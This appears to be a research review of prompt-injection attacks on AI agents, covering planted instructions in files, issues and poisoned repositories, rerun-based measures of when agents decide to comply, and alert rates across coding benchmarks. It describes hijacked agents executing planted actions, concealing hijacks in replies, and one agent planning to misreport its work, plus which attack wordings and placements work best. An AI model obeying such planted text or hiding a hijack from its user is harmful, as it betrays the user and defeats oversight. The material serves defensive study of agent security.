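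The user's request in the benchmark always makes clear which source should decide, but real requests rarely do. A user may even tell the agent to obey a file, as in a banking task that Dong and colleagues describe, where the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice precisely. The notice contained a rent increase and a planted request to redirect a recurring payment. In its reasoning, the agent rejected the planted request, but it also decided that its whole task was to read the file, and it planned to tell the user that it had followed the instructions. Dong and colleagues nevertheless counted the run as a successful attack. The trace would mislead a reader in two ways, because the rejection did not prevent the attack and the agent had also convinced itself not to do the work the user wanted.

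Planted text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. An outside contributor could write in an issue that the tests have already passed, hoping that the agent will merge a change without checking. An agent that accepts this claim reasons about it as an ordinary fact, so a search for commands finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that agents flagged manipulation most often when the planted text gave them a new objective, and least often when it misstated the current situation or the meaning of something they had observed. In such cases, it helps to check which source the agent relied on for the fact. If it cited the issue when it could have checked the test results, the trace shows which source misled it.

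### Agents that quote planted text as a warning

A careful agent may repeat the planted line to report it. Its closing message might tell the programmer that the guide contains an instruction for AI agents to add a certain address to the configuration, and that the agent has not followed it. A keyword search for the address would flag both this run and a real hijack, although the agent here did what the programmer would want.

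Zhang and colleagues distinguish noticing an injection from adopting it by judging what the finished message or document conveys, not which words it shares with the planted text. An agent that repeats a planted claim but contradicts it or marks it as unverified has not followed it. In the calendar episode, the agent is reporting the injection if it includes the address in a warning to the programmer, but it has been hijacked if it writes the address into the configuration file as a working entry. The same test applies to the reasoning, where an agent may copy out the whole planted line before rejecting it.

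An agent that quotes an injection without obeying it can still spread it. Jia and colleagues saw agents forward an article to a messaging channel with the injected text still in it. The agents had not complied with the instruction, but they had passed it on to whoever read the channel next. Similarly, a coding agent that pastes the planted line into a pull-request description as a warning may expose another agent that later reviews the pull request. The investigator should classify the original run as a refusal and record where the copy went, since other agents may encounter it there.

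## When the agent decides to follow an injection

The tool call shows whether the agent was hijacked, but not when it adopted the injected instruction. If reading the planted line determines the outcome, the reasoning that follows may mention the decision but cannot change it. If the agent decides while it reasons, the reasoning contributes to the hijack, and someone watching it could step in before the call. In October 2026 Jia and colleagues published a way to measure how much each of these happens. Their main measurement only requires running the agent again, so it works even when nobody can read the model's reasoning.

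### Rerunning an episode from the exposure point

The episodes come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, Slack, office and travel tasks for a simulated user and encounters planted text meant to divert it. None of the tasks involve programming. Jia and colleagues replayed each episode's recorded tool calls up to the exposure point, which restored the simulated bank or mailbox to its exact earlier state, and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original byte for byte. They then let the agent continue on its own, four or eight times from each exposure point, and counted how often it complied with the injection.

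All reruns from one exposure point start with identical input, so any difference between them must come from randomness in how the model picks each later token.

In the calendar episode, an investigator would restart the agent eight times from the moment the contributors' guide enters its context. The variation in what the agent writes after opening the guide affects the outcome if the agent edits the configuration file in, say, five of the eight reruns, but not if it makes the edit every time or never.

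### The read-time share

Jia and colleagues call the agent's whole context at the exposure point a state, *s*. Let *p(s)* be the probability that the agent complies when it continues from *s*, and let *ȳ* be the average of these probabilities over all states. If each run scores 1 for compliance and 0 for resistance, the variance of the scores is *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*). Part of that variance arises because some states are more dangerous than others, and the rest arises because runs from the same state can end differently:

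$$\underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}_{\text{between states}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p(s)\,(1-p(s))}_{\text{within states}}$$

The read-time share, *V*, is the variance between states divided by the total:

$$V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

If four states have compliance rates of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rate is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance between states is also 0.25. This gives *V* = 1, which means that knowing the state is enough to predict the outcome with certainty.

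If the rates are instead 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but each rate is only 0.25 from the average. The variance between states is therefore 0.0625, and *V* = 0.25. The other three quarters of the variance arises after the agent has read the injection. The attack success rate is 50% in both examples, so we can't tell from that rate alone when the agent decides.

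With only a few reruns per state, estimates of *p(s)* are rough, and the errors make the states look more different than they are. If every state had a true rate of 0.5, *V* would be 0, but four reruns of each would produce an apparent *V* of about 0.25. Jia and colleagues correct for this.

*V* limits how well anything that sees only the state can predict whether the agent will comply. A scanner can stop the attack without making that prediction, by removing the planted text from the tool output, and *V* does not limit how well it can find that text.

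A low *V* also has two possible meanings. The agent may be weighing the injection as it reasons, or it may simply behave erratically.

### Reasoning leaves more of the outcome open

Several of the models can run with reasoning on or off, so Jia and colleagues could compare the two modes from the same states. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, most thoroughly.

| Agent and tasks | *V* without reasoning | *V* with reasoning | Compliance without reasoning | Compliance with reasoning |
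|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four kinds | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, office work | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
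| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B almost always did the same thing from the same state. Reruns complied 97% of the time from banking states where the original run had complied, and 6% of the time from the other banking states. With reasoning, *V* across all four kinds of task fell from 0.91 to 0.62 (the 95% interval for the drop is 0.22 to 0.38), and the share of states whose reruns had differing outcomes rose from 7% to 28%.

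Within one kind of task, reading the injection usually determined less than it did overall, with three of the four kinds falling below the overall figure of 0.62. With reasoning on, compliance ranged from 6% in office work to 67% on Slack, and the overall figure counts these differences between kinds of task as differences between states.

Qwen's developers recommend different sampling settings for each mode, so Jia and colleagues tested the effects of the settings and reasoning separately on the banking tasks. Turning reasoning on with the settings unchanged lowered *V* by 0.24, while changing only the settings barely affected it. Reasoning also changed which states were dangerous. The compliance rates of individual states correlated at only 0.61 between the two modes, compared with 0.98 when only the settings changed. Testing an agent with reasoning off is therefore a poor guide to which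 attacks will work with reasoning on.

The evidence from other models is weaker. The drops for Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance under the main definition of compliance, although Qwen3-14B's drop is clear under AgentDojo's stricter definition. SmolLM3-3B behaved erratically in both modes, so reading the injection had settled little about its behavior that reasoning could then change.

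Jia and colleagues' conclusion that agents that reason do not decide whether to follow an injection when they read it is stronger than their results support. For Qwen3-8B, more than half of the variance still depended on the state, and reasoning did not fully determine the outcome.

How much it leaves open also depends on the wording of the attack. On banking tasks, *V* fell by 0.25 under an attack disguised as a message from the user, by 0.10 under another attack, and by 0.06 under one openly worded as an override. The agent's median reasoning length was similar in all three cases, between 1,087 and 1,202 tokens, so length alone does not explain the difference.

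Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent deliberates when an injected message seems to come from the user, because the message competes with the user's real request. An injection that openly tries to override that request would leave the agent little to weigh. If this explanation is right, reasoning should matter most for the persuasive attacks that OpenAI describes as the most effective in practice. But Jia and colleagues did not test it, and the attacks differ in more than the apparent sender. A proper test would change only the apparent sender.

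### Reasoning can raise or lower attack success

Reasoning before acting made Qwen3-8B harder to hijack, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nemotron-Nano-8B easier to hijack. Qwen3-8B's compliance rate fell from 0.42 to 0.32 with reasoning, while the rate rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.06 to 0.51 for Nemotron-Nano-8B. Jia and colleagues counted runs that reasoned until they hit the token limit as resisting, so those runs did not inflate the Nemotron figure.

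Reasoning can have opposite effects even on models with similar names. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compares two kinds of attack on Qwen-Flash in workspace, travel, Slack and banking scenarios. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate in seven of the eight comparisons, and in one the rate roughly doubled, from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at carrying out complex injected goals but not at recognising them as malicious. That is plausible for a model that would otherwise fail at the attacker's task, but it does not explain why Qwen3-8B became safer.

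Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested its own models against prompt injection in coding and browser environments. In the coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The browser tests used attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with 10 attempts in each. The figures below are attack success rates without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

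| Model | Coding, without reasoning | Coding, with reasoning | Browser, without reasoning | Browser, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% | 4.30% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29% | 0.31% | 1.01% | 0.93% |

With reasoning, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often in coding but nearly twice as often in the browser. The two environments also used different attacks, so the environment may not be what caused the difference. For the two newer models, the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. In coding, about 45 attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with reasoning and 33 without, out of 8,000 attempts each, and successes within one scenario are unlikely to be independent.

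So nobody can tell in advance whether turning reasoning on will make a particular coding agent safer. Measuring a small effect also requires repeated runs. Jia and colleagues estimate that in the travel tasks, a comparison with one run per task would get the direction of the effect wrong 14% of the time.

### Where the planted text sits in the prompt

An agent without reasoning might still give some warning before it acts. The model processes its context in order, and in some earlier test set-ups, a program reading the model's internal activations seemed able to predict partway through the context whether the agent would follow the injection. Jia and colleagues traced that early warning to an unusual arrangement of the prompt.

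The researchers ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on the same tasks in two layouts. In the usual layout, the descriptions of the agent's tools are in the system prompt, and the newest tool output comes near the end of the context. In the altered layout, the descriptions come after that output. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and looked for the earliest point in the context where it predicted compliance almost as well as it did at any point.

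| Measurement | Banking, usual layout | Banking, altered layout | Slack, usual layout | Slack, altered layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the planted text ends (0 = start of context, 1 = end) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Where the probe nearly reaches its best score | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Compliance rate | 48% | 29% | 68% | 54% |
| Complying runs that act in the step where they read the text | 29% | 7% | 66% | 53% |

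In the usual layout, almost nothing follows the planted text, so the context gives no useful warning. The altered layout puts the tool descriptions between the planted text and the agent's response. The agent also follows the planted text less often in this layout, so a benchmark that used it would make the same model look safer and easier to monitor.

Codex's harness adds each new tool output to the end of the prompt, which is close to the usual layout. If an agent with this layout acts immediately after reading an injection, any warning between the injection and the action has to come from its reasoning.

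### Cutting the reasoning partway

*V* measures how uncertain the outcome still is after the agent reads the injection, but not how quickly that uncertainty is resolved. To measure this, Jia and colleagues took runs from states whose reruns had produced different outcomes. They cut each run's reasoning at 30%, 50% or 70% of its length and had the agent continue from each cut four times.

The method has a precedent in *Thought Anchors* (2025), which reruns a model from successive sentences of its reasoning to measure how much each one changes the final answer. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty tended to matter more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that content removed from the reasoning can reappear later in different words, so an investigator who deletes a sentence about the web address and reruns the agent once could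 underestimate how much that idea mattered.

Jia and colleagues did not score individual sentences. They asked how much of the outcome the whole text up to the cut had already determined. Let *q_b(f)* be the share of continuations that comply when run *b* restarts from fraction *f* of its reasoning. The determined share is:

$$D(f) = \frac{\text{variance of } q_b(f) \text{ between runs of one state, added up over states}}{p(s)\,(1-p(s)), \text{ added up over the same states}}$$

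The top line measures how far the runs from each state have diverged by the cut. The bottom line is the variance that remained when the agent read the injection.

Suppose four runs start from one state, and two of them comply. The open variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If continuations from the four runs' halfway points comply at rates of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the variance between the runs is also 0.25 and *D* = 1, so the first half of the reasoning determines whether each run complies. If the rates are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, then *D* = 0.25. If they are all 0.5, then *D* = 0, and the first half has not changed the chance of complying.

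| Agent and tasks | *D* at 30% | *D* at 50% | *D* at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

On the banking tasks, Qwen3-8B's decision formed gradually. When the agent read the injection, 0.66 of the total variance was settled, including the share that the state had already determined. This rose to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 at the three cuts. The larger Qwen3-14B settled little between 30% and 50% of its reasoning and much more between 50% and 70%. These estimates are coarse because each row has only 32 to 39 states.

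The results are good evidence that the reasoning takes part in the decision. In the states that Jia and colleagues cut, reruns from the guide did not all end the same way, as they would have if reading the guide had settled the calendar agent's choice and the reasoning merely described it afterwards. Runs that continued from the same partial reasoning also tended to share an outcome, even though that reasoning was the only thing added since the injection.

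This argument applies only to states where the outcome varied. If an agent complies in every rerun from a state, its reasoning may be necessary for the hijack, or it may be a justification written after the fact. We can't tell which from the reruns, because none of them shows what the agent would do if its reasoning had favored resisting.

Text can also influence a decision without stating it. In the banking run whose first half mentioned neither a password nor the planted text, all four continuations from the halfway point changed the password, as the original run had. The first half had apparently settled the outcome, but a reader could not have found the decision in it.

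### When models decide in other tasks

An independent experiment also found that a model can form a decision before stating it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose a move immediately.

The model's preferred move changed six times on average and then settled, typically 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could also identify when the text committed to a move, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. An agent may therefore write a sentence such as "I'll add the address after the fix" well after its preference has settled.

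Okcu and colleagues then tested directly whether reasoning text changes the action. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move that matched the prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice always changed its preference when the model was less than 70% sure of the move it would eventually make, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases overall.

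This supports the finding about injections, but the two measurements differ. A forced choice shows which option the model is more likely to choose at that moment, whereas Jia and colleagues let the agent keep reasoning and recorded what it eventually did.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of much earlier decisions. The study trained probes on two small reasoning models to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes already scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

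The researchers also altered the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this changed the decision in 11% to 79% of test cases with reasoning on. The reasoning then often justified the new decision. One model had correctly said that it could not play a song because its only tool set the volume. After the researchers altered its activations, it decided to set the volume to 100, reasoning that this was a way to play the song.

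These results conflict less with those of Jia and colleagues than they seem to. The probes compared different requests, and some requests obviously call for a tool. In the injection study, such differences count as differences between states, which accounted for most of the variance there too. A probe can predict well across requests even if reruns of some individual requests end differently. But the made-up justifications are a reason not to treat a fluent argument for an action as proof that the argument produced it, since something other than the reasoning may have fixed the action.

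Decisions can also appear late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can abstain from acting, reports that probes predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline until at least three quarters of the way through. At the end, the probes predicted it almost perfectly.

However, probes may be detecting the words a model is about to write rather than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined points where a model was about to mention a wrong answer before settling on the right one. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the answer about to be mentioned 96.6% of the time, but a separate probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on different questions. A probe that responds just before a coding agent writes the planted web address might therefore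 be detecting the upcoming words, even if the agent is about to reject the address.

### Two predictions that failed

Before running their experiments, Jia and colleagues wrote down four claims and a success criterion for each. Two of the claims held: the early warning in the context came from the layout, and reasoning lowered *V* in two model families, Qwen3 and Nemotron.

The first failed claim was that cheap language-model detectors could tell complying runs from resisting runs of the same state after seeing 30% of the reasoning. The second was that probes reading the agent's activations would beat detectors reading its text during the first 20% of the reasoning. The probes did not beat the text detectors in any of the five settings.

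The second failure is some evidence that the decision forms gradually. If the agent had decided at the start and explained itself later, the decision might have been detectable in its activations before it appeared in its text. But Han and colleagues note about their own probes that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

Jia and colleagues added the experiment with cut reasoning after seeing these results, to explain the failures. They had therefore not predicted the gradual rise in the determined share, and the finding needs repeating on other agents and tasks.

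### How far the results carry over to coding agents

Coding tasks may give an agent more time to decide than AgentDojo tasks do. In the calendar episode, the agent reads the planted line at step 2, but it may not edit the configuration file until it has repaired the parser. In between, it writes several passages of reasoning with the planted line still in its context. Jia and colleagues cut only the first passage after exposure, so they may have missed part of the decision on the Slack tasks, where agents often complied a few turns later.

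Most of the agents they tested were also much smaller than the models people use for coding. The starting states came mostly from runs of Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so the other models usually had to continue a history they had not written.

This method is hard to use on a highly resistant agent. DeepSeek-v4-flash complied in only one of 120 reruns, which leaves almost no variation in compliance to divide into parts. For a model such as Claude Opus 5, a team would first have to find states in which the agent sometimes complies.

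A team can estimate *V* for its own coding agent if it can restore the repository and the conversation exactly. Jia and colleagues recommend rerunning each of a few hundred states four to eight times. They measured *V* for Gemini 2.5 Flash without seeing its reasoning. Measuring the determined share requires more access, because the investigator has to supply a partial trace for the model to continue. An open-weight coding agent allows this, but many hosted models do not.

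## How often coding agents raise an alert when attacked

None of the rerun experiments involved programming. Other researchers have attacked coding agents working in code repositories, and most recorded both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent raised an alert. The alert rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent flags the planted content, refuses to follow it, or warns the user. This rate is usually low, even for agents that resist nearly every attack.

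### Codex in poisoned repositories

The most detailed figures come from the benchmark CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos). In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in 20 real open-source projects and gave Codex, running on GPT-5.4, one of four ordinary jobs: set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. They also varied the wording of the request, the agent's standing instructions and the form of the planted code, for a total of 1,920 runs.

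An attack succeeded if the planted code sent a particular file to a server the researchers controlled. To find alerts, a judge model (GPT-4o) read the conversation trace, the commands and the agent's messages. It counted an alert only if the agent identified the suspicious content. Avoiding the attack by accident or giving general security advice did not count.

| Job | Attack success rate | Alert rate | User's task completed |
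|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% |

Across all four jobs, about 23% of attacks succeeded, and the agent raised an alert in about 12% of runs. Bug fixing had the lowest rates of both, so few alerts did not always mean many successful attacks. At least 90% of bug-fixing runs ended with neither a successful attack nor an alert.

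Agents could have stayed silent because they never opened the poisoned file, but this explains little. For the runs without extra standing instructions, the published percentages are enough to work out the counts:

| Job | Runs | Runs in which the agent read the poisoned file | Alerts | Successes after reading it | Successes without reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 162 | 140 | 50 | 37 | 11 |
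| Run the tests | 159 | 115 | 13 | 59 | 12 |
| Fix a bug or add a feature | 320 | 281 | 4 | 26 | 0 |

Agents fixing bugs or adding features read the poisoned file in 281 runs (88%) but raised an alert in only four of them. Some may have opened only part of a long file and missed the planted code. Agents setting up a project raised an alert in more than a third of the runs in which they read the file.

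Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between set-up and testing to the agent's goal. They argue that an agent setting up a project treats a configuration file as something to audit, while an agent running tests treats a test file as a tool to use. In the axios project, the agent spotted the planted code during set-up and warned the user before anything ran. When asked to run the tests in the same project, it read the poisoned test file, kept fixing and rerunning tests, and never mentioned the planted code.

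The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the code's location changed along with the job. Zhu and colleagues put it in a configuration file for the set-up job and in a test file for the other three jobs. Agents may be more likely to raise an alert about code in a configuration file, whatever the job. Planting the same code in the same file for every job would distinguish between the two explanations.

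The alert rates look sound. Two people labelled a sample of 192 runs and, after settling their disagreements, counted 20 alerts, the same number as the judge model. The two counts had only 17 runs in common, so the judge's label for a single run is less dependable than the overall rate.

### Harm without adoption

In 23 of the successful attacks in those runs (16%), the agent had not read the poisoned file, so it made no decision about the planted code that its reasoning could reveal.

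Suppose the attacker in the calendar episode had put malicious code in a file that runs with the tests, instead of tampering with the contributors' guide. The programmer asks the agent to fix the failing test, and the agent starts by running the tests. This runs the malicious code at step 1, before the agent has opened any files. Its reasoning up to then might be "Run the tests first to see what fails", which is a true and complete account of why it acted. The programmer would have suffered the same harm if she had run the tests herself.

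The planted program does harm when the agent runs it, whether or not the agent takes it as an instruction. Running the tests also serves the user's request, so it is neither a hijack in the sense used here nor silent compliance.

Even if the agent has read the file, it may have misunderstood the code. In one project, mybatis-plus, an agent read a poisoned build file and concluded that the machine lacked Java. It installed Java and continued the build, which triggered the attack. In another run with a differently worded request, the agent recognised the same code as an attempt to steal data and removed it. The reasoning can help an investigator explain the failure by showing whether the agent inspected the file and what it thought the code was. If the agent misunderstood the code, its reasoning will not contain a decision to obey the attacker.

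The 45.5% success rate for running tests is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent's reasoning conceals a hijack. Counting every success without an alert as concealment would include cases where the model made no decision that it could have hidden. To estimate the rate of concealment, researchers need attacks that work only if the agent chooses to do something the user did not ask for.

### Security rules raised alerts more than they prevented harm

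Zhu and colleagues tested whether written rules make an agent more careful. They gave the agent ordinary instruction files for programming work in some runs, and in others the same kind of files plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to ask before making network requests.

With the rules, the alert rate rose from 10.1% to 14.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%. The rise in alerts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in successful attacks could easily be. Agents with no instruction files had an attack success rate of 22.6%, about the same as agents with the rules.

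The researchers attribute this to late alerts, which often come while the malicious code is running or after it has run. This is plausible, since a malicious test file does its damage as soon as the agent runs it. But the researchers don't report how many runs had both an alert and a successful attack, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The effect of the rules also varied by job, which the overall figures don't show. During set-up, where agents already raised the most alerts, the rules increased the alert rate from 31% to 43%, and attack success fell from 26% to 19%. In bug fixing, the alert rate rose from zero to 2.5%, and attack success did not fall. Each figure comes from 160 runs, so the improvement during set-up might be due to chance. If the improvement is real, rules help most in jobs where the agent inspects files before running them.

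A late alert still helps investigators because it identifies the file and gives a time. Preventing the harm would require the harness to stop the agent when it raises an alert, as Zhu and colleagues recommend.

### Other agents on the same benchmark

The comparison below covers runs without extra instruction files. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that can use models from different companies.

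| Agent and model | Attack success, all jobs | Alert rate, all jobs | Attack success, running tests | Alert rate, running tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 10.5% | 44.7% | 8.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 12.8% | 41.9% | 10.6% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 11.5% |

With the same model, attacks succeeded a third as often in OpenCode as in Codex, even though OpenCode raised fewer alerts. Its lower attack success rate therefore did not come from warning users more often.

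Some agents may simply have gotten less done. According to the run records, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed its task in 36.8% of runs, OpenCode in 20.6%, and Claude Code in none of 610. These figures are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 64.3% for the same Codex runs. Claude Code's zero means either that the check for completed tasks failed or that the agent kept stopping early. An agent that stops before it runs the tests can't trigger code hidden in them.

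Very short, vague requests affected Codex similarly, reducing attack success from 25.8% to 20.5% with no increase in alerts. The agent may simply have done less work. In a case study by Zhu and colleagues on a keyboard-firmware project, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after the normal request. After the short one, it made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands, so it never reached the poisoned tests. Agents also read the poisoned file about equally often under both wordings, which fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned files, but their case study is evidence against this.

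### Agents that ignore planted instructions without comment

An attack that plants an instruction rather than a program depends on what the agent decides to do. *CodeIPI*, a test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models, gives an agent a bug to fix. In 35 of its 45 cases, an instruction is hidden in the issue text, a code comment, the README or a configuration file. The other 10 cases contain no injected instruction.

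A grading model checks whether the agent explicitly flagged the injection. The detection score counts a flag only if the agent also resisted the injection. The agents had a standing instruction to beware of injections.

| Model | Resisted the injection | Resisted it and flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 0% |
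| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 0% |

The 2.9% comes from a single run, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 remarked that the text looked like a prompt injection and then ignored it. This was the only flag in 175 attacked runs across five models. Inspect Evals gives the total as 140, which leaves out one of the models. With 35 attacked runs per model, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%. The models are also old, and the three from OpenAI are not reasoning models.

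GPT-4.1 resisted 34 of 35 injections and flagged none of them. A team relying on its alerts to find planted instructions in its repositories would have found none, even though this agent was the safest of the five.

*INFUSE* supports the same conclusion with far more runs and newer models. It tests 19 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that work by typing shell commands. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of its runs. Refusal is a narrower category than an alert, because an agent can warn the user and still finish the job. Even so, explicit refusals can explain very little of the most resistant model's safety.

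### Real attacks from GitHub, replayed on five models

Researchers wrote the attacks in all these benchmarks. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected attacks that other people had posted on GitHub. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that the website does not display but an agent receives. Manual review left 43 attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own automated helper, most often the agent that sorts new issues.

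The researchers then replayed the 43 attacks on five models without touching any live system. Each model received the issue or pull request, a short description of its role and four simulated tools, and produced one response. They also ran every item without the hidden text, and counted a response as compliance only if the model took the injected action with the hidden text but not without it.

| Model | Complied | Gave no answer | Flagged the injection | Gave no answer with the hidden text removed |
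|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Four of the five models never complied with an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight, one only in part. In four, it applied labels the attacker wanted, and in the other four it ran commands or revealed details of its environment.

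Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 24 of the 43 injections (56%), far above any overall rate in the coding benchmarks. Both Sonnet and Claude Haiku 5.5 often named the injection while completing the legitimate task. Raising an alert could have been easier here because the models were newer and the planted text was an instruction in an issue the model had just received. Codex came across its planted code among many other files during a long job.

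An alert rate is a poor guide to which model is safer. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 complied with any injection, but Sonnet flagged more than half of them and Opus flagged none. Opus gave no answer to 22 items and did not mention the injection in its answers to the other 21. A blank response blocks the attack, but the maintainer gets neither the work she wanted nor an explanation. Some of the blanks had nothing to do with the injection, since Opus also gave no answer to six items after the researchers removed the hidden text.

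The counts of flagged injections are less reliable than the counts of compliance. GPT-5.6 Terra was both the judge and one of the models tested, and the researchers describe checking its compliance verdicts by hand but not its flagging verdicts. The 43 attacks are also not independent, because one account had posted the same bait issue in eleven repositories. A single response shows only the first step of an attack, and an agent that starts with harmless commands might comply or raise an alert several calls later.

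### Scoring what the user can see

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack counted as successful only if the agent raised no alert. Fifteen of the 41 scenarios put the agent in a software repository, for example to fix a bug or review a pull request. Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts in these coding scenarios, compared with 3.13% when the agent operated a graphical interface and 4.82% when it used other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they began with excerpts from real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training.

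In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model then scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed both the injection and the action. Others included whether the agent misled the user about what it had done. The attack passed only if every score was above 7, a threshold the organisers chose from experience with earlier competitions.

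The organisers removed any reasoning before the judge scored the tool calls and the reply. So an agent with reasoning switched on could have described the whole attack in its reasoning and still have counted as concealing it.

Hijacked agents often failed to conceal the hijack in their replies. Across all kinds of scenario, attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed only 23.7% of the time. The other replies either revealed something about the hijack or failed another criterion. An agent's closing message can therefore expose a hijack even when the attacker has tried to prevent that.

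### No study scored the reasoning by itself

The studies can't be ranked against one another because their attacks, success criteria and definitions of an alert differ, and their judges read different parts of the run.

| Study | Attack success | Alerts | What the judge read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 23% (8.6% to 45.5% by job) | 12% (1.3% to 34.9% by job) | The conversation, commands and messages |
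| Inspect Evals, five models | 2.9% to 31.4% | 0% to 2.9%, among agents that resisted | The agent's output, with no separate score for reasoning |
| *INFUSE*, 19 models | 3.2% to 41.9% | Refusals only, at most 1.0% | The recorded run |
| Nakibly and Babo, five models | 0% to 19% | 0% to 56% | One response, including tool calls |
| Dziemian and colleagues, coding scenarios | 2.51% | No alert rate, since success usually required concealment | The last turn, without reasoning |

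Only the competition's organisers say they left the reasoning out. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the conversation trace included summaries of the agent's reasoning, but it cannot have included the full text, because OpenAI withholds it.

An alert rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents notice an attack. If the calendar agent writes "Odd, an instruction for AI agents, I'll skip it" in its reasoning and then reports only that the tests pass, it has noticed the injection without alerting the programmer. A judge who reads only the reply would group this run with those in which the agent never considered the line. In the runs where Zhang and colleagues' judge read its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion more often than agents raised alerts in most of these studies. However, the tasks were too different for the gap to show how much agents leave out of their replies.

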